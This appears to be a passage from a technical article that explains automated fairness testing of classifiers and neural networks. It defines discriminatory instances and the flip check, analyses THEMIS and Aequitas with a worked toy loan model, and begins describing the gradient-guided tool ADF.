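# Automated search for discriminatory test inputs in neural networks

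## What a discriminatory input is and why it has to be searched for

Fairness testing checks whether software treats people unfairly. Much of the work concerns classifiers, machine-learning models that assign each input one of a few labels, such as "approve" or "reject" for a loan application. The tester names an attribute that should not affect the decision, such as gender, race or age, and looks for applications whose label changes when only that attribute changes. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, presented THEMIS, to their knowledge the first tool to generate such tests automatically. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, surveyed 100 papers and dated 89% of the literature to 2019 or later. Most of the tools discussed here work on tabular data, where each row describes a person and each column an attribute, and many of the later ones target neural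 networks.

### Definitions

Suppose a model takes n attributes, and attribute i takes values in a set Iᵢ. The *input domain* is the product I₁ × I₂ × … × Iₙ, which contains every combination of these values, whether or not such a person exists. Some attributes are *protected*, meaning that they should not change the decision. The tester specifies which ones, depending on the application.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, give the definition that most later work follows. An input x is a *discriminatory instance* of a model D if the input domain contains another input x′ such that

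- x and x′ differ in at least one protected attribute,
- x and x′ agree in every other attribute, and
- D(x) ≠ D(x′).

The two inputs form a *discriminatory pair*. The conditions are symmetric, so x′ is also a discriminatory instance. Papers also call a discriminatory instance a discriminatory input, a discriminatory sample or an individual discriminatory instance (IDI).

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from four numbers representing age, relationship, type of employer and occupation. The model predicts "no" for {23, 1, 3, 7} and "yes" for {33, 1, 3, 7}. Only the age differs, so the first input is a discriminatory instance with respect to age.

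Some models return a score instead of a label. For these, *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018), which introduced the search tool Aequitas, counts an input as discriminatory when |f(x) − f(x′)| > γ. The user chooses the threshold γ, and a larger γ leaves fewer discriminatory inputs to find. The tester must also decide how to handle continuous attributes such as income, because the definition in THEMIS assumes a fixed set of values for each attribute. Galhotra and colleagues suggest sorting continuous values into bins, and Zhang and colleagues do this too.

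### The flip check

Deciding whether a given input is discriminatory is simple. In a *flip check*, the tester runs the model on every combination of protected values, holding the other attributes fixed, and sees whether the label ever changes.

Checking whether an input is discriminatory takes up to N runs of the model, where N is the number of combinations of protected values. The Census Income data, a common benchmark, record two values for sex and five for race, so checking both together takes up to ten runs per input. If the tester also protects age and sorts it into ten bands, the maximum rises to 100. Zhang and colleagues extended their tool to text, where one protected attribute, country, has 160 possible values. A check can stop at the first change of label, but inputs that turn out not to be discriminatory need all N runs, and on most models these are the large majority.

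Du and Chen observe that most experiments avoid the growth in N by protecting one attribute at a time. Galhotra and colleagues proved that the share of discriminatory inputs can never fall when the tester adds a protected attribute, because an input whose label changes with gender alone is also discriminatory with respect to gender and race together. Checking each attribute separately can miss discriminatory inputs, since a model may treat an applicant the same after a change of gender or race alone but differently after a change of both.

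The flip check does not need a known correct answer. Software testers call a way of telling whether an output is right an *oracle*, and none exists for an invented loan applicant, because nobody knows whether that person would have repaid. Galhotra and colleagues get round this by comparing the model's two outputs with each other. If they differ, the model has failed, whichever output was right. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) classes this idea as a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a program's outputs on related inputs must relate. Udeshi and colleagues point out that the tools therefore raise no false alarms relative to the definition, since they have run the check on every input they report.

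The check can miss problems, though. A model that rejects everybody passes it, and so does a model that never receives the protected attribute, even if another attribute stands in for it. Udeshi and colleagues describe ethnic groups that live in particular parts of a city, so that a bank's model can infer ethnicity from an address. The survey by Chen and colleagues separates two definitions. *Causal fairness*, which the flip check tests, concerns a change in the protected attribute alone. *Counterfactual fairness* also involves changing the attributes that depend causally on the protected one, which requires knowing what those are. Some recent work moves partway towards the second definition. For rule-based programs, the procedure in *Fairness Invariants* (2026) flips the protected attribute and updates the attributes that depend on it before comparing the outcomes.

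People have to judge whether it is wrong for the output to change when only the chosen attribute changes. Galhotra and colleagues use "discrimination" for any causal effect of that attribute on the output, and they note that software built to recognise cats should discriminate between cats and dogs.

### A toy model

A model small enough to check by hand shows where discriminatory inputs lie in the input domain. It has two ordinary attributes, income a and savings b, each a whole number from 0 to 9, and one protected attribute, group, which is 0 or 1. The model approves a loan when a + b is at least 10 for group 0, or at least 8 for group 1. The domain has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 inputs, two for each of the 100 combinations of a and b.

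| a + b | Group 0 | Group 1 | Combinations of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | reject | reject | 36 |
| 8 or 9 | reject | approve | 19 |
| 10 to 18 | approve | approve | 45 |

The discriminatory instances are those with a + b equal to 8 or 9. Nine combinations add up to 8 and ten add up to 9, so 19 of the 100 are discriminatory. They lie in a thin diagonal band between the two approval lines. Applicants below the band fail under both rules and applicants above it pass under both, so group affects the outcome only for applicants close to a *decision boundary*, the line at which the model's label changes.

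There are four ways to change one attribute of the discriminatory instance (4, 4) by one unit. The steps to (5, 4) and (4, 5) give a sum of 9 and stay in the band, while the steps to (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 7 and leave it, since group 1 is then rejected too. Half the steps therefore lead to another discriminatory instance, compared with 19% of inputs drawn at random. The rate is similar across all 19 instances, where 36 of the 76 possible single-unit steps, or 47%, land on another instance, even if steps off the edge of the grid count as failures.

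Udeshi and colleagues justify local search in the same way for real models. They rely on *robustness*, the tendency of a model's output to stay the same when its input changes slightly. If both members of a discriminatory pair keep their labels after a small change, the changed pair is also discriminatory. The argument fails when one member crosses its group's boundary, as the group 1 member does in the step to (3, 4).

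### Individual and group discrimination

The definitions so far concern *individual discrimination*, in which two people who differ only in protected attributes receive different decisions. *Group discrimination* concerns rates, and Galhotra and colleagues measure it as the difference between the highest and lowest share of favourable decisions across groups. If a loan program approves 23% of one race and 65% of another, its group discrimination score is 0.42.

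A program can treat individuals differently because of their race and still have a group score of zero. The THEMIS paper illustrates this with an imaginary loan program and two races, green and purple. If the program gives different answers to two applications that differ only in race, and errs in the opposite direction on another pair, the two biases cancel and the group score is zero. In the paper's other example, the program lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. Both groups have the same approval rate, but the program uses different procedures for them.

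In the toy model every flip favours group 1, so the 19-point gap between its approval rate (64%) and group 0's (45%) equals the share of discriminatory instances. The two would differ if the lower threshold applied to group 1 when a is at least b, and to group 0 when a is less than b. The same 19 combinations would still be discriminatory, but ten would favour group 1 and nine would favour group 0. The approval rates would be 55% for group 1 and 54% for group 0, and an auditor who looked only at rates would see almost no sign of discrimination.

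Galhotra and colleagues proved that, over the full input domain, the group score never exceeds the share of inputs on which the protected attribute changes the decision. The rule no longer holds on a real population. Their example is a loan program that uses only income and savings, with customers among whom older people tend to have more of both. Age never changes a decision, so the flip check finds nothing, but older applicants still get more loans. They call a score computed on part of the domain *apparent discrimination*.

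Search tools have concentrated on individual fairness. *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (Mamman, Imam and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies, two of which dealt with group fairness.

### Why the domain cannot simply be listed

The toy model has only 200 inputs, so one can run it on all of them, but each further attribute multiplies the total. In the Census Income data, seven categorical attributes (type of employer, education, marital status, occupation, relationship, race and sex) already allow 752,640 combinations. The 41 listed countries of origin raise that to about 31 million, and age, weekly hours and capital gains multiply it further. Many of the combinations, such as a female "husband", describe nobody, so an input that a tool finds may fit the definition even if it could not occur in practice.

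Du and Chen report that the number of unique samples for the datasets in their experiments ranges from 9.2 million to 4.13 × 10¹⁵. At a million model runs a second, testing every sample would take about nine seconds for the smallest and 131 years for the largest. Exhaustive testing is therefore possible for the smallest of these domains, at least with a fast model, but impractical for the largest.

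Random sampling is the obvious alternative to search, and it is often enough to show that discrimination exists. If a share d of the domain is discriminatory, the chance that n random draws include at least one discriminatory instance is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. For 500 draws, that chance is 99.3% if d is 1%, but 0.05% if d is one in a million. Sampling therefore works poorly when instances are rare, and it is slow when the tester wants many of them, because on average only a share d of the draws are discriminatory. Du and Chen say the goal of fairness testing is to find as many unique discriminatory instances as possible. Zhang and colleagues consider a few examples inadequate because they intend to retrain the model on what they find.

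A search that finds no discriminatory instances proves little on its own. If 1,000 random draws contain none, the tester can be about 95% confident that d is below 0.3%, but a domain of 4 quadrillion inputs could still contain trillions of them. Ruling out every instance requires *verification*, in which a solver reasons mathematically about the model. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) accordingly lists verification tools separately from testing tools.

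### Two phases, and two kinds of access

Most search tools combine the two ideas. In the *global phase*, a tool searches the whole input domain for a first set of discriminatory instances, called *seeds*. In the *local phase*, it makes small changes to each seed's non-protected attributes, runs the flip check on every result, and keeps the discriminatory ones. On the toy model, random draws in the global phase would land in the band about once in five attempts, and the local phase would then find more instances along it with a success rate near one half.

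Each phase makes up for a weakness in the other. Local search is efficient but stays close to its starting point, so if a model has several separate bands, the search needs seeds in each one. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the global phase as serving diversity and the local phase as serving quantity.

How a tool chooses the next input depends on what it can get from the model. A *black-box* tool, such as THEMIS or Aequitas, receives only the model's outputs. Udeshi and colleagues stress that Aequitas does not need source code. A *white-box* tool also uses the model's internals. ADF, by Zhang and colleagues, computes gradients, which measure how strongly and in which direction the output responds to a small change in each attribute. ADF can follow the gradient towards a decision boundary, which a black-box tool has to find by trial. An outside auditor who can submit applications to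 a bank's model but cannot inspect its weights can use only black-box tools.

### The three usual datasets

Studies in this field repeatedly use three public tables from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, an online archive of research data, and the tools' rankings depend heavily on them. The tables are *Adult* (1996), *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) and *Bank Marketing* (2012). The row and attribute counts below come from their repository pages.

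| Dataset | Rows | Attributes | Prediction | Protected attributes in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income (also called Adult) | 48,842 | 14 | Income above $50,000 a year | Age, race, gender |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit risk | Age, gender |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | 16 | Whether a client takes out a term deposit | Age |

Census Income comes from the 1994 US census, and Bank Marketing from a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns. Versions vary between papers. For example, Zhang and colleagues use 13 attributes for Census Income and report only 600 rows for German Credit. In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), Census Income and German Credit are the most used datasets, appearing in 48 and 37 papers.

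These datasets are popular but flawed. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) rates the Census Income task as contrived because few institutions need to guess whether someone earns more than $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (2021) describes the threshold as idiosyncratic and reports that almost all the Black and female people in the dataset fall below it.

German Credit has a worse problem, because it has no column for sex. One attribute combines sex with marital status, and according to the repository's corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), the usual code table contains severe errors. Single men and women who are not single share a code, so sex cannot be recovered from it. A tool can still flip a "gender" value derived from that attribute, and the label may still change, but this is little evidence of how the model treats men and women. Several comparisons of tools report counts of discriminatory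 inputs for gender on German Credit, and these are best treated as a measure of how well a search works on one more model.

### Density and the number of instances found

*Density* is the share of the input domain that consists of discriminatory instances. Galhotra and colleagues call it the causal discrimination score, and THEMIS estimates it by random sampling. The toy model has a density of 19%. Density depends on the model and on the domain the tester declares, but not on the testing tool. If savings in the toy model could run from 0 to 19 under the same approval rules, the 19 discriminatory combinations would be out of 200 instead of 100, and density would fall to 9.5%.

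The number of discriminatory instances found depends on the search method and on the *budget*, the limit on generated inputs, model queries or time. Zhang and colleagues ran Aequitas and ADF on the same Census Income network, with gender as the protected attribute. Aequitas found 2,930 instances and ADF found 47,644, so the count alone does not measure how unfair a network is.

The *success rate*, the share of distinct generated inputs that are discriminatory, does not estimate density either, because a good local search is designed to raise it by staying where discriminatory inputs are. Udeshi and colleagues tested a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, that had been designed to be fair. About 70% of the inputs that Aequitas generated in its most directed mode were discriminatory, while the estimated density was 3.86%. Treating the success rate as the density would overstate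 the problem about eighteenfold.

Mamman and colleagues list three measures commonly used in studies of individual discrimination: the number of test cases generated, the proportion that are discriminatory, and the time taken. All three describe how well a tool searches. Studies also count discriminatory instances differently. Du and Chen, for example, count both members of a pair, so two discriminatory pairs make four instances.

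### Two tools named Aequitas

Udeshi and colleagues' search tool, Aequitas, shares its name with an unrelated toolkit for auditing group fairness, which Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024) extended in *Aequitas Flow*. The audit toolkit does not generate test inputs. It takes a model's predictions, the true labels and each person's group, and computes error rates and other metrics for each group. Unlike the flip check, it therefore needs the correct answers. *How fair are we?* (2024), a survey, also classifies the search tool under group fairness, although Udeshi and colleagues state that they test individual fairness. From here on, Aequitas means the search tool.

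## Random sampling and guided perturbation: THEMIS and Aequitas

THEMIS and Aequitas both draw random inputs and run the flip check on them. Galhotra and colleagues built THEMIS to measure how much a program discriminates, so it samples the whole input domain evenly and returns a percentage. Udeshi and colleagues built Aequitas to collect as many discriminatory instances as possible, so it uses random inputs only to find seeds and then searches around them.

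### How THEMIS measures discrimination

To use THEMIS, a tester supplies a program to run, the attributes to test, a confidence level, an acceptable margin of error and an input schema, which lists every attribute and the values it can take. To measure causal discrimination, THEMIS repeats three steps:

1. Draw an input at random, giving every value of an attribute the same chance.
2. Run the flip check on it.
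3. Update p, the share of the r inputs drawn so far whose output changed, and stop sampling if the estimate is precise enough.

To measure group discrimination, THEMIS takes each combination of protected attribute values and samples the other attributes to estimate the share of favourable outputs. Testers can also supply their own inputs, such as a sample that resembles a bank's customers. THEMIS computes the scores on those inputs but reports no confidence level, because it cannot determine how representative they are.

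*Themis* (Angell, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates version 2.0 of the tool on a ten-line loan program. The program approves green and orange applicants who earn more than $50,000, and applicants of any other race unless they earn between $50,000 and $100,000. THEMIS reports a causal score of 66.9% for race. If the schema has three equally likely income brackets, the exact score is two thirds, because race affects the decision only in the lower two brackets. Every race gets loans in two of the three brackets, so the exact group score for race is zero.

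THEMIS also lists the input pairs behind a causal score. In the demonstration, the program approves an orange man who earns between $50,000 and $100,000 and rejects a blue man who is otherwise identical. A programmer can trace both runs to see where they diverge.

### When THEMIS stops sampling

After a minimum number of draws, THEMIS computes a margin of error after each further draw and stops once the margin is below the tester's limit:

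error = z · √(p(1 − p) / r)

Here z depends on the confidence level and is about 2.58 for 99%. The number of draws varies by program because it depends on p. At 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05 (five percentage points), THEMIS needs about 664 draws if p is 50%, 239 if p is 10%, and 27 if p is 1%, unless the minimum number of draws is higher.

This standard formula for a proportion works badly when the proportion is near zero. If none of the inputs drawn so far is discriminatory, p and the computed error are both 0, so THEMIS stops at the minimum number of draws and reports a score of zero. But after 100 draws without a hit, up to about 4.5% of inputs could still be discriminatory, at 99% confidence.

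In *FairLay-ML*, an undergraduate thesis, Yu (2023) ran THEMIS on 72 classifiers. THEMIS found no discriminatory instances in 50 of them, whereas a check of the training data found none for only 35. Yu concludes that uniform random inputs are a poor way to measure discrimination because real people are not spread evenly over the input domain.

The stopping rule may explain the gap just as well. Yu gives the sample size as 50,000 inputs, but the published scores suggest much smaller samples. Four of the 72 models have a causal score of 0.0097, the lowest score above zero. At 99% confidence and a margin of 0.025, the rule stops after 103 draws if one of them was a hit, and 1/103 is 0.0097. Yu also reports a score of 0.01379 for a retrained model, which equals 2/145, and the same rule stops after 145 draws if two of them were hits. If THEMIS did stop this early, a model with a density of 1%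 would have scored zero at least a third of the time. The training-data check covered between 1,000 and 45,211 rows, so it had far more chances to find an instance.

### Caching and pruning

Because a tester may not know in advance which attributes matter, THEMIS can search for every set of attributes on which a program's score exceeds a threshold θ. With 13 attributes there are 8,191 non-empty sets, and testing each one separately takes a lot of computation.

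THEMIS saves some of this work by storing the output of every input it has run. It can reuse an input generated to test gender when it tests gender and race together, and use the same runs to compute both the group score and the causal score.

Pruning saves much more. It relies on *monotonicity*, the fact that adding an attribute to a set never lowers either score. The previous section explained why this holds for the causal score.

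The proof for the group score uses averages. Suppose a program approves 40% of men and 30% of women, which gives a score of 0.10. Adding race splits the men into equally large subgroups, one for each race, whose approval rates average 40%, so at least one subgroup has a rate of 40% or higher. Likewise, at least one subgroup of women has a rate of 30% or lower. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is therefore still at least 0.10.

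If the discrimination score for gender alone exceeds θ, so does the score for every set that contains gender. THEMIS tests small sets before large ones, so with 13 attributes it could skip the other 4,095 sets that contain gender. It reports only the smallest sets whose scores exceed θ. A set's causal score is never below its group score, so if the group score exceeds θ, the causal score does too.

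Galhotra and colleagues measured how much pruning reduced testing on 20 programs, using a threshold of 75%, 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05. The number of tests fell by an average factor of 2,849 for group discrimination and 148 for causal discrimination. A few programs with very large reductions raise these averages. For one modified logistic regression, the group tests fell from 7,033,150 to 672, while for one decision tree they fell by a factor of only 1.2. The geometric means, which extreme values affect less, are 151 and 26.4. Programs that discriminate more allow more pruning, because small sets exceed the threshold sooner. Pruning does not help when testing only for gender discrimination, since there is just one set to test.

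### What THEMIS found in 20 programs

Twelve of the 20 programs came from four systems that researchers had designed to avoid discrimination: a modified logistic regression, two modified decision trees and a modified naive Bayes classifier. The other eight were standard classifiers. Galhotra and colleagues trained them on the Census Income and German Credit data.

One decision tree, designed to avoid group discrimination by gender, had a group score of 0.52% and a causal score of 11.27% for gender on Census Income. Changing only gender changed its prediction for about one input in nine, but the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out in the overall rates.

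Fairness on one attribute also did not carry over to others. The same tree had a causal score of 38.40% for race. A naive Bayes classifier designed to be fair on race scored 0.08% for race and 34.50% for gender. Scores were higher for combinations of attributes. The decision tree scored about 11% for gender, 36% for marital status and 37% for race, but 77% for all three together.

The results also give a rough idea of the sampling error. Several of the reported causal scores are lower than the group scores, by up to 1.7 percentage points, which would be impossible if the scores were exact. Differences of that size between programs may therefore mean little, but the gap between 0.52% and 11.27% is far larger. Galhotra and colleagues say that THEMIS verified that many of the programs do not discriminate by race or gender, but sampling alone cannot establish this.

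### The arithmetic of rare instances

If a fraction d of the input domain is discriminatory, finding at least one discriminatory input with 99% probability takes ln(0.01) / ln(1 − d) random draws, or about 4.6/d when d is small.

| Density | Draws for a 99% chance of at least one instance | Average draws to collect 10,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 459 | 1 million |
| 0.35% | 1,314 | 2.9 million |
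| 0.01% | 46,050 | 100 million |

The 0.35% row corresponds to a real model. Udeshi and colleagues tested a small neural network that predicts income from census data and found that about 0.35% of random inputs were discriminatory with respect to gender. The share was higher in all seven tasks in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022), each of which pairs a dataset with a protected attribute. Among 1,000 random inputs, it ranged from 0.7%, for gender on Census Income, to 9.7%, for race on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, and averaged 4.1%.

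At these densities, random sampling can show that a model discriminates. Even on the network with a density of 0.35%, a tester needs about 1,300 flip checks, or 2,600 model runs for an attribute with two values, which takes seconds on a fast model. Sampling becomes slow only when the tester wants thousands of discriminatory instances.

Measuring a low density precisely also takes many samples. With a margin of 0.05 (plus or minus five percentage points), as in the pruning experiment, THEMIS cannot distinguish the network's density of 0.35% from the zero density of a perfectly fair network. At 99% confidence, estimating 0.35% to within a tenth of its value takes about 189,000 draws.

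### The two phases of Aequitas

In its global phase, Aequitas draws inputs uniformly at random, as THEMIS does, and keeps every discriminatory instance as a seed. The tool's public code, *Aequitas Fully Directed Sklearn*, sets the number of draws to 2,000. If 0.35% of inputs are discriminatory, this gives about seven seeds. Udeshi and colleagues write that the phase finds a discriminatory instance with high probability if one exists, but their illustration assumes that 1% of inputs are discriminatory.

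The local phase takes each seed in turn and changes it one step at a time. Each step has four parts:

1. Choose one non-protected attribute.
2. Change its value by −1 or +1.
3. Run the flip check on the new input and save the input if it is discriminatory.
4. Update the probabilities that govern the next choice, and continue from the new input.

Aequitas keeps two probabilities for each attribute. The *attribute probability* is the chance of choosing that attribute to change, and it starts out equal for all attributes. The *direction probability* is the chance that the change is −1 rather than +1, and it starts at 0.5. The public code takes 1,000 steps from each seed. A tester can also stop Aequitas after a set time or number of instances.

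The tool has three versions, which differ only in how they update these probabilities. *Aequitas random* never changes them. *Aequitas semi-directed* adjusts the direction probability of the attribute it has just changed by 0.001, as follows:

| Result of the flip check | After a change of −1 | After a change of +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | Raise by 0.001 | Lower by 0.001 |
| Not discriminatory | Lower by 0.001 | Raise by 0.001 |

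A direction becomes more likely if it leads to a discriminatory instance and less likely if it does not. *Aequitas fully directed* makes the same adjustment and also learns which attributes to change. When changing an attribute produces a discriminatory instance, it adds 0.001 to that attribute's probability and rescales all the attribute probabilities to sum to 1. In experiments by Udeshi and colleagues, the fully directed version performed best, and Aequitas found 9.6 times as many discriminatory inputs as random testing on average.

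### A few steps on the toy model

In the toy model from the previous section, an input is discriminatory when income a and savings b add up to 8 or 9. Suppose the fully directed version starts from the seed (4, 4) and happens to make these four changes:

| Step | Change | New input (a, b) | Sum | Discriminatory? | Chance of −1 for a | Chance of −1 for b | Chance of choosing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
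| Start | none | (4, 4) | 8 | yes | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | a + 1 | (5, 4) | 9 | yes | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.5005 |
| 2 | b + 1 | (5, 5) | 10 | no | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.5005 |
| 3 | b − 1 | (5, 4) | 9 | yes | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.5000 |
| 4 | a − 1 | (4, 4) | 8 | yes | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.5005 |

Step 1 succeeds, so Aequitas becomes slightly more likely to choose income and, when it does, to increase it. Step 2 fails, so downward changes to savings become more likely. Three of the four steps land on discriminatory instances, but step 3 returns to (5, 4) and step 4 returns to the seed. Aequitas stores its results as a set, so the four steps add only one new instance besides the seed.

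The probabilities barely change in four steps. Raising a direction probability from 0.5 to 0.6 takes 100 more upward updates than downward ones. On Census Income, with 12 non-protected attributes, 1,000 steps change each attribute about 83 times, so one seed can shift an attribute's direction probability by about 0.08 at most. The user sets the size of the adjustment. Udeshi and colleagues warn that a large value can overshoot, so that Aequitas never explores some discriminatory regions, while a small one makes the directed versions behave like the random one. They tried a few values before their results stabilised.

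Running Aequitas for more steps on the toy model would not produce a useful direction probability. From a sum of 8, going up succeeds and going down fails, and the update rule favours upward changes after either result. From a sum of 9, it always favours downward changes. The best direction depends on the current sum, but Aequitas stores only one direction probability per attribute, so the adjustments largely cancel out and the probability stays near 0.5. Direction probabilities help more when a discriminatory region extends a long way in one direction.

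Adjusting the attribute probabilities can be more useful. Suppose the toy model also received the last digit of the applicant's phone number and ignored it. When income and savings summed to 8 or 9, changing the digit would always give another discriminatory instance, while changing income or savings would do so only about half the time. The fully directed version would therefore learn to change the digit more often. This would raise the share of successful steps, but each combination of income and savings has only ten possible digits, so the search would soon repeat inputs until it changed income or savings again.

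### The robustness assumption

Local search depends on the model's robustness. Udeshi and colleagues acknowledge that many models have *adversarial inputs*, where a tiny change alters the output, but argue that such inputs cover only a small part of the domain, since finding them takes specialised techniques.

General robustness is not quite enough, however, because at least one member of a discriminatory pair is often close to a decision boundary, where labels change most easily. The success of the search therefore depends on how wide the discriminatory region is compared with the size of a step.

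In the toy model, the density of discriminatory inputs is not enough to predict whether local search will work. If the discriminatory band covers w consecutive sums, a single step stays inside it with probability of about 1 − 1/w, ignoring the edges of the grid. That is about 50% for the original band of two sums and 90% for a band of ten. If group 0 instead needs a sum of 10 and group 1 needs a sum of 9, only inputs with a sum of exactly 9 are discriminatory. These make up 10% of the domain, so random sampling finds them easily, but every single step from one of them leads to a sum of 8 or 10, neither of which is discriminatory.

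The size of a step also depends on how the data encode each attribute. Adding 1 to income in dollars is a tiny change, but if the tester has sorted age into ten-year bands, adding 1 to age makes the applicant a decade older. For categories such as occupation, neighbouring codes may stand for very different jobs. There is little reason to expect even a robust network to give the same output after such a change.

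Another difficulty is that the published algorithm never goes back to the seed. It continues from the latest input even after a step that fails. In the toy model, if a step off the edge of the grid leaves the input unchanged, the random version is equally likely to be anywhere on the grid after a few hundred steps. It then lands on discriminatory instances 19% of the time, no more often than random sampling. Real domains are larger, so the search stays near the seed for longer. On Census Income, an attribute that changes 83 times in random directions typically ends up about nine units from where it started. That is enough to put marital status, which has seven values, anywhere in its range, but it is a small change for an attribute with thousands of values.

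Aequitas performed worse on neural networks than on most other models. In Udeshi and colleagues' test on a small network, fewer than 3% of the inputs that the fully directed version generated were discriminatory. Zhang and colleagues later reported that both THEMIS and Aequitas perform far worse on deep networks than on traditional classifiers.

### One set of probabilities for all seeds

Aequitas sets its probabilities once, before the local phase begins, and carries them over from one seed to the next. Zhang and colleagues criticise this use of a single distribution for all inputs.

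The problem appears when seeds lie in different regions. Suppose the search around one seed lowers the direction probability for income to 0.3, so that 70% of the changes to income are upward. If the next seed lies at the upper edge of its region, most changes to income will move the input out of that region. Restoring the probability to 0.5 takes 200 more updates that raise it than lower it, but 1,000 steps on Census Income update each attribute's probability only about 83 times. The search around the second seed would end before the probability returned to 0.5, so the results also depend on the order in which Aequitas processes the seeds.

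Resetting the probabilities for each seed would not fix this, because a single seed provides too few updates of 0.001 to change them much. Larger updates would change them faster but could overshoot. The gradient-based tools avoid this trade-off by computing a direction separately for each input.

Mamman and colleagues describe two variants of Aequitas, each replacing one phase. KOSEI replaces the probabilistic local search with sequential perturbation, which changes the attributes in turn. CGFT replaces the random global phase with *combinatorial testing*, which in its simplest form chooses a small set of inputs in which every pair of values of any two attributes appears at least once. The seeds can therefore come from more varied parts of the domain. Galhotra and colleagues had already suggested combinatorial testing to improve THEMIS.

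### The public code and the published algorithm

The script *Aequitas Fully Directed Sklearn* differs from the published algorithm, which matters when Aequitas is used as a baseline. The script can choose the protected attribute as the one to change, which wastes the step because the flip check tries every value of that attribute anyway. It also lowers an attribute's selection probability after a failed step, while the published rule leaves it unchanged.

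A more serious difference is that the script raises the probability of changes that lead to non-discriminatory inputs, the opposite of what the paper describes. The classifiers in the paper return −1 or +1. To check an input, the script adds the two outputs and takes the absolute value, which gives 0 when the labels differ and 2 when they agree. The update code then treats any nonzero value as a success.

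The search can still find discriminatory instances because the script runs it through basin-hopping, a SciPy optimisation routine that looks for inputs with a low value. By default, the routine always accepts a step that lowers the value or leaves it unchanged, but only about 14% of steps that raise it from 0 to 2. After rejecting a step, it returns to the previous input. On the toy model, with all probabilities left at their starting values, the search would spend about 63% of its time on discriminatory instances, compared with 19% for the published algorithm.

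Udeshi and colleagues may have run their experiments with a different version of the script. If they used this one, the published update rule cannot explain why the fully directed version did better than the random one. Later studies that ran this code as a baseline tested a different algorithm from the one in the paper.

### How Aequitas estimates density

Aequitas estimates the density of discriminatory inputs separately from its search. It draws m inputs uniformly at random, runs the flip check on each and records the percentage that are discriminatory. It runs K such trials and averages the results. By the law of large numbers, the average approaches the true density as K grows. Udeshi and colleagues found that with 1,000 inputs per trial, the average settled after 400 trials.

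Averaging 400 samples of 1,000 gives the same estimate as one sample of 400,000, so Aequitas estimates discrimination the way THEMIS does, but with a much larger sample and no early stopping. For the small neural network, which has an estimated density of 0.39%, a sample of that size gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37% to 0.41%. Udeshi and colleagues report 0.36% to 0.42%. The estimate is precise enough to show whether retraining has reduced discrimination, which is what Aequitas uses it for.

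Their other estimates vary in precision. For the random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, the estimated density is 8.84%, with an interval of 8.78% to 8.91%. For a standard support vector machine it is 0.33%, with an interval of 0.14% to 0.51%. The second interval is about ten times as wide as 400,000 draws would give, and is consistent with a sample of about 3,700.

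## Search guided by the network's gradients: ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and DICE

Aequitas learns by trial and error which attributes to change, and it applies what it learns in the same way to every seed. For a neural network, the gradient calculation used in training can show more directly, for any single input, how strongly each attribute affects the output and in which direction. *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), which uses this gradient to guide its search. The 2021 article by Zhang and colleagues gives ADF's full algorithms and extends them to text. EIDIG, NeuronFair and DICE keep ADF's two phases but change how the gradient guides them. All four are white-box tools, so the tester needs access to the network itself.

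### Input gradients and adversarial attacks

The *input gradient* contains one number for each attribute, the rate at which a chosen output of the network changes when that attribute increases slightly and the others stay the same. Backpropagation computes all these numbers in one backward pass through the network.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three inputs and no nonlinear functions. The input x₀ reaches the output y₀ by two routes, one with weights 0.5 and 0.5 and the other with weights 1.0 and 0.2. The gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45, so raising x₀ by 1 raises y₀ by 0.45. In a real network the gradient changes with the input, so it is exact only for tiny changes and gives only an estimate of the effect of a whole-unit step.

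*Adversarial attacks* use input gradients to fool a network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that is large when the network gives the desired label a low probability. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to raise the loss. In the Fast Gradient Sign Method, the attacker computes

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where J is the loss, θ the weights, y the label and ε the size of the change. The sign function turns each number in the gradient into −1, 0 or +1, so each attribute with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, in the direction that makes the label y less likely.

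A fairness tester needs more than the gradient at one input to find a discriminatory pair, whereas an attacker is looking for a small change that flips the label of one input.

### ADF's global phase

ADF groups the training rows with k-means, which puts similar rows in the same cluster, and takes its seeds from the clusters. Aequitas instead draws its first inputs from anywhere in the domain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose tool in *MAFT* follows the same workflow as ADF, give the number of clusters as four and take seeds from each in turn.

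For each seed x, ADF repeats these steps up to ten times:

1. Run the flip check on x. If x is discriminatory, save it and go to the next seed.
2. Otherwise, look at all the inputs that differ from x only in protected attributes, and choose the one whose output differs most from that of x. Call it x′.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x and at x′.
4. Compare the two gradients for each non-protected attribute. If they have the same sign, move the attribute one unit in that direction. If not, leave it alone.
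5. Replace any value outside its valid range with the nearest valid one, and start again from the new x.

ADF needs only one discriminatory instance per seed from this phase. Wang and colleagues report that if one exists near the seed, the search usually finds it in fewer than five rounds.

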